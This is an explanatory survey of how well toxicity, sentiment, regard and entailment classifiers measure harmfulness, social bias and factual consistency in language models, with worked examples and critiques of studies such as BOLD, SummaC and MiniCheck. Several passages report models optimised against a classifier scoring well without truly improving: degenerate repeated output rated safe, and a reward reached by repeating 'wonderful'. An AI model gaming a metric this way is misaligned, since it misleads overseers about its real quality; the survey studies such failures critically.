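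GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English before detoxification. When Xu and colleagues increased the strength of GeDi, a detoxification method in which a second model trained on non-toxic text influences the choice of words, the ratio rose to nearly 400.

They also asked crowdworkers to compare the detoxified models' continuations with GPT-2's. The workers found the continuations from all four methods less toxic. But the continuations were consistently worse when the prompt was in African American English, and the models tended to change the subject. Workers preferred GeDi's text to GPT-2's for staying on topic only half as often with these prompts as with prompts in White-aligned English.

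Xu and colleagues attribute this to biased labels in the training comments. If annotators label a dialect as toxic too often, a method that pushes a model away from toxic comments also pushes it away from the dialect. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the general loss of quality came from training on comments and testing on tweets. If African American English was rarer in the comments, that mismatch could also have hurt it more, so biased labels may not explain the whole gap.

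The problem extends beyond models from 2021. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filters that developers use on training data. The filters reduced harmful content but also made groups vulnerable to discrimination even more underrepresented.

### A gap between dialects that raters did not find

Welbl and colleagues also gave their models tweets to continue. For the model trained with the strictest filter, Toxicity Probability was 0.22 for prompts in African American English and 0.14 for prompts in White-aligned English. The gap disappeared in the human ratings, where average toxicity was 0.02 for African American English and 0.04 for White-aligned English.

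They treat this as a sign of the limits of automatic evaluation. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because they collected only 100 texts for each combination of model and dialect, with standard errors of 0.03 and 0.04. The gap in the automatic scores is also small per output. If the 25 continuations of each prompt were independent, Toxicity Probabilities of 0.22 and 0.14 would correspond to flagging about 1.0% and 0.6% of individual outputs. A hundred ratings per dialect could not reliably detect a difference of 0.4 percentage points, so the human study doesn't support the gap but can't rule it out either.

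Loss has a blind spot of its own. Suppose an output filter lets a rejected text through with a tiny probability ε and otherwise makes the model try again. The filtered model then gives any text at least ε times its original probability. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by at most

−(ln ε) / n

With ε at one in a hundred million and a text of 100 tokens, the limit is 0.18. A filter could stop the model from producing almost any passage about actresses and still raise the loss on those passages by at most 0.18. Welbl and colleagues conclude that a large gap in loss between groups is evidence of bias, but a small gap is not evidence of fairness.

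### Recent work that optimises against a classifier

Some recent methods directly lower the toxicity score. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, make small changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. They keep the changes that lower the Perspective score of the model's continuation, and stop once the score is below 0.5. On a set of difficult prompts, the share with at least one of three continuations scoring above 0.5 fell from 63.9% to 0.3%.

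A result close to zero is to be expected when the stopping rule and the measure use the same classifier and threshold. With DeStein, a rival method, 6.2% of the prompts had a continuation above the 0.5 threshold, about twenty times as many as with the new method. But DeStein's average maximum score was lower, at 0.116 against 0.156, though it reduced fluency more.

Saglam and Kalogerias call Perspective "the ground-truth oracle" for their method. The invented classifier in the earlier table shows the problem with treating a classifier as ground truth. If a developer discards everything it flags from the original model's 100,000 passages, 95,050 remain, including 1,000 toxic passages that the classifier missed. The measured toxicity is then zero, but the true rate is about 1%. That is still a large improvement on the original 5%, but further testing with the same classifier can't reveal the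 remaining toxic passages.

The method again did better than its rivals at similar fluency when Detoxify replaced Perspective in the evaluation, so the gain was not specific to Perspective. This second evaluation is less useful for detecting errors that the two classifiers share, and there may be many, since Detoxify learned from comments that Jigsaw released. Human ratings of the texts that pass the threshold would be a stronger test.

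Optimisation can produce better scores than human writing does. *Text Detoxification* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two models to rewrite toxic sentences, and both beat human rewrites on an automatic score that combined toxicity removal, preservation of meaning and fluency. The models may have become better than people at this task or only better at raising the score, and the score alone can't distinguish between the two.

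People also care about how much of the original text a rewrite keeps. Park (2026), in *When Does Span-Guided Detoxification Help?*, had 31 people compare two rewrites of each of 60 offensive texts. One rewrite changed only the offensive words, and the other could change the whole sentence. The raters preferred the freer rewrite for 39 texts and the narrower one for 15. Their most common reason for choosing the narrower one was that it avoided unnecessary changes.

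For 30 of the texts, Park also ranked the rewrites automatically, using a weighted mix of similarity to the original and reduction in the Perspective score. The narrower rewrite ranked first 86.7% of the time when only similarity counted, and 23.3% when only toxicity counted. Park did not train a model against the classifier, but a developer who did would have to choose that weight without guidance from the toxicity score.

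A model can avoid toxic text by writing nothing meaningful. In *CausalDetox*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) steered the model LLaMA-3-8B away from toxicity. In one test, doubling the steering strength lowered the toxicity score from 0.145 to 0.099 but raised perplexity, here a sign of unnatural text, from 17 to 78.

Dong, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme case in *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification*. They edited the parameters of several chatbots to stop them from answering harmful requests, and used another language model to judge whether the answers were safe. Unsafe answers almost vanished, but three of the edited models produced almost nothing except repeated text, such as the word "Car" over and over. The judge was right to rate these answers as safe, since they contained nothing harmful. Dong and colleagues now count both repetitive and unsafe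 answers as failures, and use the total to choose the strength of the edit.

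## Sentiment and regard classifiers as measures of social bias

Researchers also use classifiers to check whether a language model writes less favourably about some groups than about others. They have the model continue prompts such as "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as", score the tone of each continuation with a sentiment tool, and compare the averages. If the text about one group is consistently more negative, the model may have learned a prejudice against that group. An advantage of comparing averages is that an error that shifts both groups' scores equally doesn't affect the difference between them.

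The weak point of using sentiment scores to measure social bias is that they describe the tone of a whole text, whereas bias concerns how the text presents the people in it.

### How VADER scores a sentence

The usual tool for these comparisons is VADER, which Hutto and Gilbert built for social media. It looks up each word's rating in a list, adjusts the ratings with a few rules, adds them up, and converts the total to a score between –1 and 1. The rules cover exclamation marks, capital letters, words such as "extremely", negation and the word "but". To set the size of some adjustments, they had 30 people rate altered versions of the same tweets. One exclamation mark strengthens a text by about 0.29, and putting a word in capitals adds about 0.73. In Hutto's *Source code for nltk.sentiment.vader*, a negation multiplies a word's rating by –0.74, so "good" (1.9) becomes about –1.4 in "not good".

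One of their example sentences is "The food here is great, but the service is horrible."

1. "Great" has a rating of 3.1 and "horrible" –2.5. The other words count as zero.
2. "But" halves the ratings before it and multiplies those after it by 1.5, which gives 1.55 and –3.75.
3. The total, x, is –2.2.
4. The final score is x / √(x² + 15), or –2.2 / √19.84, which is about –0.49.

Whether this sentence counts as negative depends on the threshold. Hutto and Gilbert used ±0.05, which makes it negative. *About the Scoring*, a page in vaderSentiment's documentation, gives ±0.5 as typical, which makes it neutral. Ending the sentence with an exclamation mark would lower its score to –0.54, which is negative at either threshold. At ±0.5, a single "great" is enough to make a text positive, but a single "good" is not.

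VADER works well on the kind of text it was made for. Its scores for tweets had a correlation of 0.88 with the average rating of 20 people, about as high as one person's ratings did. But it doesn't account for whom the words describe.

### Tone and regard

In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) tested whether sentiment is an adequate substitute for bias. They ran VADER and another sentiment tool on the sentence "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years", where XYZ stands for a member of some group. Both tools rated it neutral. Sheng and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, *regard*, or how a text would lead most people to think of the person it describes.

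The instructions to annotators show how sentiment and regard differ. Being a doctor raises regard for the person described, being an escort lowers it, and being a waitress leaves it unchanged. Being murdered by a neighbour also leaves regard unchanged, because it reveals nothing about the person's character. Being fired usually lowers regard, while being laid off usually doesn't.

| Sentence | Sentiment | Regard |
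|---|---|---|
| XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy. | Positive | Negative |
| XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone. | Negative | Positive |
| XYZ was very bright and was always helpful. | Positive | Positive |
| XYZ was a major bully. | Negative | Negative |

To find out how often sentiment and regard differ, they wrote five openings about respect ("XYZ was known for") and five about occupation ("XYZ worked as"). They replaced XYZ with six groups (women, men, Black, white, gay and straight people) and had two language models continue the sentences. Three annotators then rated each of 360 continuations for both sentiment and regard, with the group's name hidden so that their opinion of the group would not affect the rating. Dropping mixed and unclear cases left 302 texts.

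| Correlation between | Respect | Occupation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's sentiment and people's regard | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| VADER and people's sentiment | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| VADER and people's regard | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

For the respect prompts, people's ratings of tone and regard closely agreed, since text about someone's reputation is full of words like "kind" and "brilliant". The distinction matters more for occupations, which writers usually mention in neutral words even when the job carries a stigma. VADER, which measures tone, can therefore miss stereotypes about work, which are among the biases that researchers most want to detect.

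These correlations probably make VADER look more accurate than it is. For each opening, Sheng and colleagues picked three continuations that VADER had scored as positive and three it had scored as negative. This excluded texts it had scored as neutral, such as the sentence about the pimp.

They also trained a regard classifier on 212 of the texts. It was right on about 79% of 30 test texts, a sample so small that the true accuracy could easily be ten points higher or lower. On new text from GPT-2, the gaps between groups were larger in the classifier's negative regard ratings than in VADER's negative sentiment ratings, so they concluded that sentiment scores may understate bias.

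Regard scores can also miss stereotyping. If a model always describes women as nurses and men as engineers, it stereotypes both, but their regard scores may be equal because readers respect both jobs.

### BOLD and the Llama 2 report

Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) turned this kind of test into a large benchmark, *BOLD*. Its 23,679 prompts are the beginnings of English Wikipedia sentences about professions, gender, race, religion and political ideology. Dhamala and colleagues call a model biased if it disproportionately writes text that people often see as negative, unfair, prejudiced or stereotypical about a group. They scored the continuations with VADER, a toxicity classifier, Sheng and colleagues' regard classifier and ratings of emotional words. For professions, they instead compared male and female words, which can detect the stereotype that nurses are women and engineers are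 men.

The gender prompts are all about actors. VADER classified 6.9% of the texts about men as negative and 4.7% of those about women, which Dhamala and colleagues interpreted as a bias against men. The regard classifier, however, classified texts about men as positive more often than texts about women in all six sources (Wikipedia and five language models or settings). For GPT-2, it also classified texts about women as negative more often (33.0% versus 27.9%).

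Dhamala and colleagues checked the sentiment scores against human labels, which later users of the benchmark seldom do. Crowd workers labelled 1,960 of the gender texts, and VADER's labels matched theirs 81% of the time. Most of that agreement came from neutral texts. Workers agreed with only 46% of VADER's negative labels, and VADER identified only 53% of the texts that workers labelled negative. The correlation was 0.52, well below the 0.88 for tweets, although the two studies calculated it differently.

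More than half of the negative labels are wrong, so false positives alone could produce a gap of 2.2 percentage points if they are more common in texts about men. This is plausible for actors' biographies, because a word list can't distinguish a man who plays a killer from one who is a killer, and men may get more of the violent roles. The researchers could have used the workers' labels to settle the question by reporting VADER's errors separately for men and women. They also tested only whether VADER detects tone, and did not check the regard classifier on the new texts.

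Sheng and colleagues changed only the name of the group in their prompts, but BOLD takes its prompts from articles about different people and ideas, so a gap between groups may reflect what those articles are about. Equal scores would also be the wrong target for some groups. For example, Dhamala and colleagues included fascism but did not treat negative text about it as bias, and they were troubled by how often some models wrote about it positively.

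Meta used BOLD in its 2023 report on Llama 2, a family of openly available models. The report gave the average VADER score for each group, alongside toxicity scores from another test. After training for chat, the models wrote more positively overall. We can learn little about bias from that rise alone. If the average for one group goes from 0.30 to 0.50 and the average for another from 0.20 to 0.40, the model has become more positive about both, but the gap between them is still 0.10.

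Feng, Fang and Evans (2026), in *The Illusion of Debiasing*, separate the two kinds of change. For K groups with average sentiment μ₁ to μ_K, they calculate the average difference between pairs of groups:

Gap = 2 / (K(K − 1)) × Σ_{i<j} |μ_i − μ_j|

They then had three chat models continue BOLD prompts while adopting personalities, such as a very agreeable one. The personalities changed the overall tone but didn't consistently narrow the gap. Someone who looked only at the averages might have concluded that an agreeable chatbot is fairer.

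### Three metrics and several verdicts

Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, found that sentiment, regard and toxicity often disagree about the same text, although they should broadly agree if they all measured a model's bias. The researchers divided the average score for texts about women by the average for texts about men. A ratio above 1 favors women if the metric is sentiment or regard, but men if it is toxicity.

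When GPT-2 completed BOLD's gender prompts, the toxicity ratio rose from 1.07 at 10 new tokens to 1.43 at 50. The regard ratio fell slowly as the texts got longer, while the sentiment ratio stayed close to 1. A researcher could therefore conclude that longer outputs make the model much more biased against women, slightly more biased, or no more biased, depending on the metric.

When the generated text was 10 tokens long, lowering the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 changed which gender had the more toxic text. In the religion prompts, text about Sikhism was 18 times as toxic as text about Hinduism at 10 tokens and 3.8 times at 40.

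Some of this instability comes from using ratios. BOLD has only 12 prompts about Hinduism, so with 20 continuations each, the average covers 240 texts. When nearly all of them score close to zero, one or two high scores can multiply the average. Ratios work even less well for sentiment, because VADER's averages can be zero or negative. Averages of 0.02 and 0.01 also differ by the same amount as averages of 0.42 and 0.41, but the first pair gives a ratio of 2 and the second gives 1.02.

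Different tools for the same metric also disagreed. These are the ratios for GPT-3 at a temperature of 1.0. The second prompt set consists of short templates such as "The woman is the most".

| Prompts | New tokens | Regard | Sentiment (VADER) | Toxicity (Detoxify) | Toxicity (Perspective) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 10 | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.83 | 0.85 |
| BOLD | 30 | 1.04 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 0.83 |
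| Templates | 10 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.22 | 1.30 |
| Templates | 30 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 1.31 | 1.29 |

On BOLD, Detoxify rated texts about women as much more toxic than those about men, Perspective rated them as less toxic, and VADER rated them as more positive. If these scores are all supposed to measure bias against women, they lack convergent validity.

VADER measures tone, regard classifiers measure social standing and toxicity classifiers detect abuse, so a text can score well on one and badly on another. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which a man rapes a bride. Detoxify scored it 0.98 for toxicity, but it contains no insult to her, and by Sheng and colleagues' rules it should not lower regard for her either. Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *VIBE* that the emotional tone of a whole response can differ from how it portrays a named person or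 group.

This reply works for sentiment and regard. Sheng and colleagues designed regard to differ from sentiment, so not every difference between them is a failure. But accepting the reply means giving up the claim that any one of these scores measures bias as a whole. It also can't explain why the two toxicity columns, Detoxify and Perspective, disagree on BOLD about which gender has the more toxic text, since they share a construct and are both based on Jigsaw's comments.

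Akyürek and colleagues also compared VADER with a second sentiment tool, which gave the opposite result for GPT-2 (ratios of 1.03 and 0.94). This evidence is weaker because both ratios are close to 1 and the second tool may not measure sentiment at all. The model they link to for it was trained on SQuAD, a dataset for answering questions about a passage.

They recommend reporting results for several metrics, tools, prompt sets and sampling settings in one table, together with human ratings of some of the texts. That makes it harder to pick a convenient result, but when the columns disagree, readers need the human ratings to decide which one to believe. The human ratings column in the example table is blank.

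### The same tools in 2026

Researchers still use these tools, mostly with little new evidence that the scores measure bias. *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu, 2026) compared two ordinary models with VaultGemma, which was trained with differential privacy to limit what it can memorise from any one document. The researchers classified each BOLD continuation as positive, neutral or negative and measured how much the share of each label differed between groups. The table gives the average difference in percentage points, so lower is better.

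| Model | Gender, regard | Gender, sentiment | Race, regard | Race, sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma-1B | 0.75 | 2.60 | 1.01 | 3.09 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 5.36 | 6.46 | 1.80 | 2.80 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.98 | 2.25 | 2.34 | 3.81 |

VaultGemma is the least biased model for both gender and race when measured by regard, and ranks second for both when measured by sentiment. Some of the differences are too small to interpret, such as 2.60 against 2.25. There were probably only about 1,100 texts per gender, judging by the toxicity results, so the difference between genders in each share has a standard error of up to two percentage points. The much larger contrast in the first column is harder to attribute to chance. Toxicity was below 0.5% for every group, so there is almost no toxicity to compare.

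Tenorio and colleagues concede that sentiment may capture tone more than stereotypes. They use the same ±0.5 thresholds as BOLD, and the main text describes no human check of the scores on their own models' outputs.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) checked their measure of refusals by hand but did no similar audit of the regard scores they used to measure negativity. They gave two chat models BOLD prompts and signalled the user's identity either by stating it or by writing the instruction in a dialect. They detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", then read 504 responses and found that the search had produced no false positives and missed very few refusals. To measure negativity, they subtracted the regard classifier's score for the original Wikipedia text from its score for the response, which is a sensible way to allow for grim subject matter.

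Haq and Saldías found only small differences in regard. On a scale from 0 to 1, responses to instructions in African American English were 0.006 more negative than responses to white users, and responses to instructions in Singaporean English were 0.016 more negative. An unvalidated classifier could produce differences of that size by reacting to a blunter style. A more negative response can also be a better one. In one example, some responses mentioned a former congressman's "legal trouble", while the responses to dialect instructions stated plainly that a court had convicted him of corruption. Haq and Saldías acknowledge that automated regard scores may miss context, and they recommend human evaluation.

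Feng and colleagues chose VADER because Perspective is about to close and had flagged almost nothing in their models' outputs. They had a language model rate a balanced sample of the texts to see whether the results depended on the scorer. Most papers do less, but this check does not replace human ratings.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) compares BOLD, scored for sentiment, regard and toxicity, with a method social scientists often use to measure prejudice. The method asks people to judge fictional job applicants or tenants whose gender, nationality and other attributes vary. Weeber and colleagues collected about 17,500 such judgements from people and many more from 11 language models. Chat models often judged marginalised groups more favourably than other groups, but less explicit tests still found bias against the marginalised groups. The researchers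 suspect that naming a group prompts the models to give the socially approved answer. The human judgements help interpret results from the fictional cases, but they don't test whether VADER or the regard classifier scores BOLD texts correctly.

*MASCRDM* (2026), which describes a system for reducing legal and ethical risks during training, treats sentiment closer to zero as less biased. Suppose one model's average sentiment is 0.1 for both men and women, and another's is 0.1 for men and –0.1 for women. Each group's score is 0.1 from zero, so the models rate as equally biased, although only the second treats the groups differently. A model that wrote warmly about everyone would rate worse than either. The rule measures neutrality, which may be a reasonable goal for an encyclopedia, rather than equal treatment.

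### Sentiment as a stipulated reward

In some alignment experiments, a sentiment classifier needs no validation because the researchers have made its score the goal. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues did this in 2023 when they introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. In one test, the model had to continue the opening of an IMDb film review in a positive tone. The researchers generated pairs of continuations and marked as better the one that a sentiment classifier scored as more likely to be positive.

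"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model Is Secretly a Reward Model" compares how much reward different training methods gain for a given amount of change to the original model. An exact comparison requires the true reward for every text, which can't be known when the reward is human approval. The experiment therefore defines the true reward as a sentiment classifier's score, so a text that repeats "wonderful" twelve times counts as a success if it scores highly. Direct preference optimisation gained more reward than the rival methods for the same amount of change, and this result holds even if the classifier misjudges some film reviews.

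If someone cited the film-review test as evidence that the method makes reviews sound more positive to readers, or that it works equally well with human preferences, the classifier's mistakes would matter, as Perspective's did for Saglam and Kalogerias. People are less consistent than a classifier, and they would tire of reading "wonderful" repeatedly. Rafailov and colleagues tested summaries and dialogue separately, using GPT-4 as the judge, and compared GPT-4's choices with people's for the summaries.

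## Entailment classifiers as measures of factual consistency

Researchers use NLI models to measure *factual consistency*, which is a given source's support for a text's claims, whether or not the source is true. NLI models suit this task because they take in two texts, such as a summary and the article it summarises. Toxicity and sentiment classifiers can't compare the two because they take in one text at a time.

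A consistent summary contains only sentences that the article entails. If an article reports that a factory dismissed 200 workers, the sentence "The factory cut jobs to please its investors" is inconsistent even if it is true, because the article doesn't support it.

The label that an NLI model learns to predict is close to factual consistency, much closer than a toxicity score is to harmlessness. The texts differ more, because NLI premises are mostly single sentences, such as photo captions, while a news article often has 30 sentences or more.

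### From sentence pairs to whole documents

In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) cite an early test in which off-the-shelf NLI models detected inconsistent summaries with 52% accuracy, barely better than guessing. They suspected that the inputs were too long.

In an example from Laban and colleagues, the last of three summary sentences has no support in a four-sentence article. An NLI model still gave a 0.91 probability of entailment when it was run on the whole article and summary. Laban and colleagues then ran the model on all 12 pairs of an article sentence and a summary sentence. The highest entailment score was 0.98 for the first summary sentence, 0.99 for the second and 0.04 for the unsupported third.

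The simplest version of SummaC averages these best scores, which gives 0.67. If E_ij is the probability that article sentence i entails summary sentence j, and the summary has N sentences, the score is

(1/N) × Σ_j max_i E_ij

This version is called zero-shot because it needs no training beyond the NLI model's own. On six collections of human-labelled summaries, it reached a balanced accuracy of 72.1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing gives 50%. The best method without NLI, which generates questions and compares the answers found in the two texts, reached 69.4%. SummaC-Conv, a second version that learns to combine all the scores for a summary sentence instead of taking the highest, reached 74.4%.

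Splitting the texts into sentences mattered less than the example suggests. It raised zero-shot accuracy from 56.4% to 70.3% for an NLI model trained only on Multi-Genre NLI. But Laban and colleagues' best NLI model, which was also trained on VitaminC, scored 72.1% with or without splitting. VitaminC is a dataset in which people wrote claims that one version of a Wikipedia sentence supports and another refutes. Better training data seem to have improved accuracy about as much as shorter inputs did.

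Taking the highest score also makes false matches more likely in longer articles, because each article sentence is another chance for one. If the NLI model wrongly finds entailment in 1% of pairs, and these errors are independent, an invented summary sentence has a 28% chance of matching at least one sentence in a 33-sentence article, the average length in one of the six collections. An accurate summary sentence can also score low if it combines facts from two article sentences and neither is enough alone.

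### How averaging hides a false sentence

Suppose a summary has two sentences whose best entailment scores are 0.95 and 0.10, and the second is invented. Zero-shot SummaC gives the summary (0.95 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.525. Adding a sentence copied from the article, which scores 0.99, raises the result to 0.68, even though the invented sentence is still there.

| Summary | Average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
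| Two sentences, one invented | 0.525 | 0.10 |
| The same, plus one copied sentence | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| The same, plus five copied sentences | 0.86 | 0.10 |

The copying corrects no errors, but it lets the summary pass at a threshold of 0.6. Whether this is a fault depends on what the score is used to claim. The average is a reasonable estimate of how much of a summary the article supports, but a poor way to check whether a summary of a patient's notes contains an invented dose.

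Using the lowest sentence score would solve this, but when Laban and colleagues tried it, balanced accuracy fell from 72.1% to 68.8%. This is probably because a single mistake by the NLI model can then give the whole summary a low score. If the model wrongly gives a low score to 10% of supported sentences, a consistent five-sentence summary has a 41% chance of containing at least one of them.

### Shortcuts in the training data

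An NLI model can also give the right label for a bad reason. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses without their premises, which should have left it doing no better than guessing. It labelled 67% of the photo-caption test pairs correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%. On Multi-Genre NLI it scored 52% to 54%, against 35% for the most common label.

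The clues came from how crowd workers wrote their sentences. To contradict a caption, they often added "nobody" or "never", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out most activities. "Cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. The workers' instructions may have contributed, because their example of an entailed sentence was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were two of the strongest signs of entailment.

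Full NLI models seem to have used these clues. The best of the three that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 93.4% on the caption pairs that the hypothesis-only classifier got right and 72.7% on the others. The second score is still far above guessing, so the model had learned something about the relation between the sentences. Having language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers doesn't remove the problem, since *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found similar clues in theirs.

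A second shortcut, word overlap, is more worrying for summaries, which reuse many of the source's words even when they get the facts wrong. "The doctor was paid by the actor" doesn't entail "The doctor paid the actor", though the first sentence contains every word of the second. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) counted the Multi-Genre NLI training pairs in which every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise. The correct label was entailment for 2,158 of them and non-entailment for 261. A model could therefore do well by assuming that matching words mean entailment.

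To test for this, McCoy and colleagues built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs with complete word overlap, half of them entailments. Four models trained on Multi-Genre NLI were almost always right when the answer was entailment. When it wasn't, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT, the most advanced of the four, scored 0% when the two sentences had swapped subject and object. Crowd workers were also only 76% accurate on HANS, but they did equally well on entailments and non-entailments.

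More varied training data largely fixed the problem. Most of the models did very well on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs, equal to about 8% of the original training set. The improvement did not always extend to sentence types missing from the added data. In one such test, BERT scored 0% on passive sentences that entailed their hypotheses, probably because none of the passive sentences in the added pairs entailed theirs.

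### What TRUE and FRANK found

By 2022 the models were larger and the results much better. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) compared 12 metrics on 11 datasets of summaries, chatbot replies, paraphrases and claims about Wikipedia. Each metric's score is its AUC for separating consistent from inconsistent texts, multiplied by 100, so guessing gives 50. The average scores leave out two datasets that overlap with SummaC's training data.

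| Metric | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Large NLI model, given the whole source | 81.5 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 81.4 |
| Question generation and answering | 80.7 |
| Best of the other metrics | 72.2 |
| Word overlap | 63.8 |

Averaging the scores from the three best methods for each text raised the AUC to 86.0, so the methods made partly different mistakes. Honovich and colleagues recommended that developers start with large NLI models and question-answering methods.

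The results on PAWS, one of the datasets, resolve much of the concern about word overlap. Its makers created many of the pairs by swapping words, for example by exchanging the names of an album's producer and its drummer. Word overlap scored 51 on PAWS, close to guessing. The large NLI model scored 86 and SummaC 88, which they could not have done by matching words.

Honovich and colleagues read 180 texts that at least one of the top three metrics had misclassified. Of these, 21 were accurate except for a subtle inconsistency, the situation in which averaging does the most harm. Metrics also flagged harmless personal remarks in chatbot replies, such as "I've never heard of stamps", because the source didn't support them. In 35 of the 80 texts where all three metrics disagreed with the human label, the label was wrong, compared with 10 in a random sample of 100.

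In *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021) examined which errors the metrics detect. Three crowd workers classified the errors in each sentence of 2,250 machine-written summaries. Some errors concern a single statement, such as naming the wrong vaccine or the wrong year. Others concern the links between statements, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person or two events in the wrong order. A summary can also add information that the article doesn't contain.

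The two entailment-based metrics in the study, FactCC and DAE, are both older than SummaC. Both detected wrong statements and added information to some extent. FactCC detected almost none of the errors in the links between statements, while DAE, which checks each grammatical relation in a sentence separately, was the best of all the metrics at detecting them. FactCC was trained on summaries corrupted by rule, and Pagnoni and colleagues concluded that artificial errors need to go beyond simple pronoun swaps.

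The metrics agreed only weakly with human judgments, with correlations of 0.20 for FactCC and 0.16 for DAE. These correlations control for the summarization system and the news dataset. Without that control, some metrics looked much better than they were. Errors appeared in 43% of CNN/Daily Mail summaries and 92% of XSum summaries, which copy much less of the article, so a metric that only detected copying would appear to detect accuracy.

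*TRUE* shows the size of this effect. Word overlap had an AUC of 76 on the FRANK summaries, which mix the two collections, but between 46 and 64 on four sets that each come from one collection. The large NLI model and SummaC scored between 71 and 84 on those four sets, so copying can't explain most of their success.

### Checkers trained for the task

Developers have since trained models specifically to check one text against another, and some use them inside hallucination detectors. AlignScore, from 2023, was trained on 4.7 million examples converted from seven tasks, including NLI, question answering and paraphrase detection. Wang, Kulkarni and Qi (2024) explain in *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* that AlignScore splits the source into chunks of about 350 tokens, takes the best score for each sentence of the claim, and averages those scores. SummaC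 combines its scores in the same way.

AlignScore was also unreliable on small changes to names and numbers. It gave 0.99 to a correct sentence about Napoleon's marriage to Marie Louise and 0.97 when Wang and colleagues misspelt her name as "Mari Louze". It gave 0.98 to a correct sentence about mountains "2,000 ft" high, but 0.02 when the comma was removed.

Wang and colleagues cleaned AlignScore's training data of 4.7 million examples, cut it to about a tenth of its size, and added examples with altered names and numbers. The new model scored the misspelt name 0.44 and the number without a comma 0.86. Its average AUC across four benchmarks was 83.1, compared with 79.6 for AlignScore. Most of the gain came before they added the altered examples, which suggests that many of the original examples contributed little to AlignScore's performance.

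*MiniCheck* (2024) uses training data designed to make shortcuts fail. GPT-3.5 broke each claim into separate facts, and GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact, both of which are needed to confirm it. GPT-4 then wrote a document containing all the sentences, which supports the claim, and other documents with one sentence missing, which usually don't. Because the same claim appears with similar documents and opposite labels, a model can't succeed by looking at the claim alone.

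The developers tested their model on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines ten datasets, mostly of text by recent language models. The figures are balanced accuracies.

| Checker | LLM-AggreFact |
|---|---|
| SummaC-Conv | 62.1% |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 67.9% |
| AlignScore | 70.4% |
| MiniCheck | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% |

MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4, and running it on the whole test set cost $0.24 instead of $107. It also did much better than an NLI model 14 times its size, so size does not make up for unsuitable training data. But on answers to expert-written questions, MiniCheck scored only 59.0% and GPT-4 only 59.2%.

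SummaC-Conv did better than the zero-shot version on SummaC's own benchmark but worse in MiniCheck's evaluation. SummaC set a separate threshold for each dataset using labelled examples, while MiniCheck used the midpoint of the scale for every dataset. The texts also differ, so the thresholds may not fully explain the reversal. Still, someone who downloads a checker and has no labelled examples can't tune the threshold the way SummaC did.

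### Easy cases and hard cases

Good accuracy on a benchmark doesn't show what a checker responds to. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested this for six metrics: SummaC-Conv, the question-answering method QuestEval, three purpose-trained checkers (AlignScore, MiniCheck and UniEval), and GPT-4o-mini prompted to rate consistency.

They first trained a small neural network to predict people's labels from superficial features only, such as the number of word pairs that the summary shared with the source, the share of names that appeared in both, and how much shorter the summary was. They classed a text as easy if the network predicted its label correctly and with confidence, and as hard if it was confident and wrong. Texts with uncertain predictions made up a middle group.

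All six metrics did best on the easy texts and worst on the hard ones. On texts of medium difficulty, SummaC-Conv and QuestEval already declined sharply, while the purpose-trained checkers and GPT-4o-mini declined less. Ramprasad and Wallace conclude that the metrics may rely on superficial cues.

This test probably overstates the problem, because wrong human labels are concentrated in the hard group. Suppose 10% of the labels are wrong, and the small network identifies the true answer for 80% of texts. If these errors are independent, the network disagrees with the label on 26 texts in every 100, and in eight of those the label is wrong. About 31% of the hard texts are then mislabelled, compared with under 3% of the others, so even a perfect checker would appear to do badly on the hard texts.

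### Corrections, harmless edits and empty phrases

Ramprasad and Wallace's second test is more convincing because it measures how the score changes when a summary is edited. They took summaries in which people had found and corrected an error. They also had a language model rewrite the uncorrected summaries in ways that should preserve the facts, such as paraphrasing, reordering sentences or replacing words with synonyms. A good metric should give a higher score after a correction and about the same score after one of these rewrites.

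GPT-4o-mini came closest to this pattern. Scores from QuestEval and SummaC-Conv did not rise meaningfully after corrections. MiniCheck and UniEval often gave lower scores when a rewrite used a negative without changing the meaning, such as "did not realize" in place of "mistakenly believed". Ramprasad and Wallace only spot-checked the rewrites, so a few may have introduced real errors.

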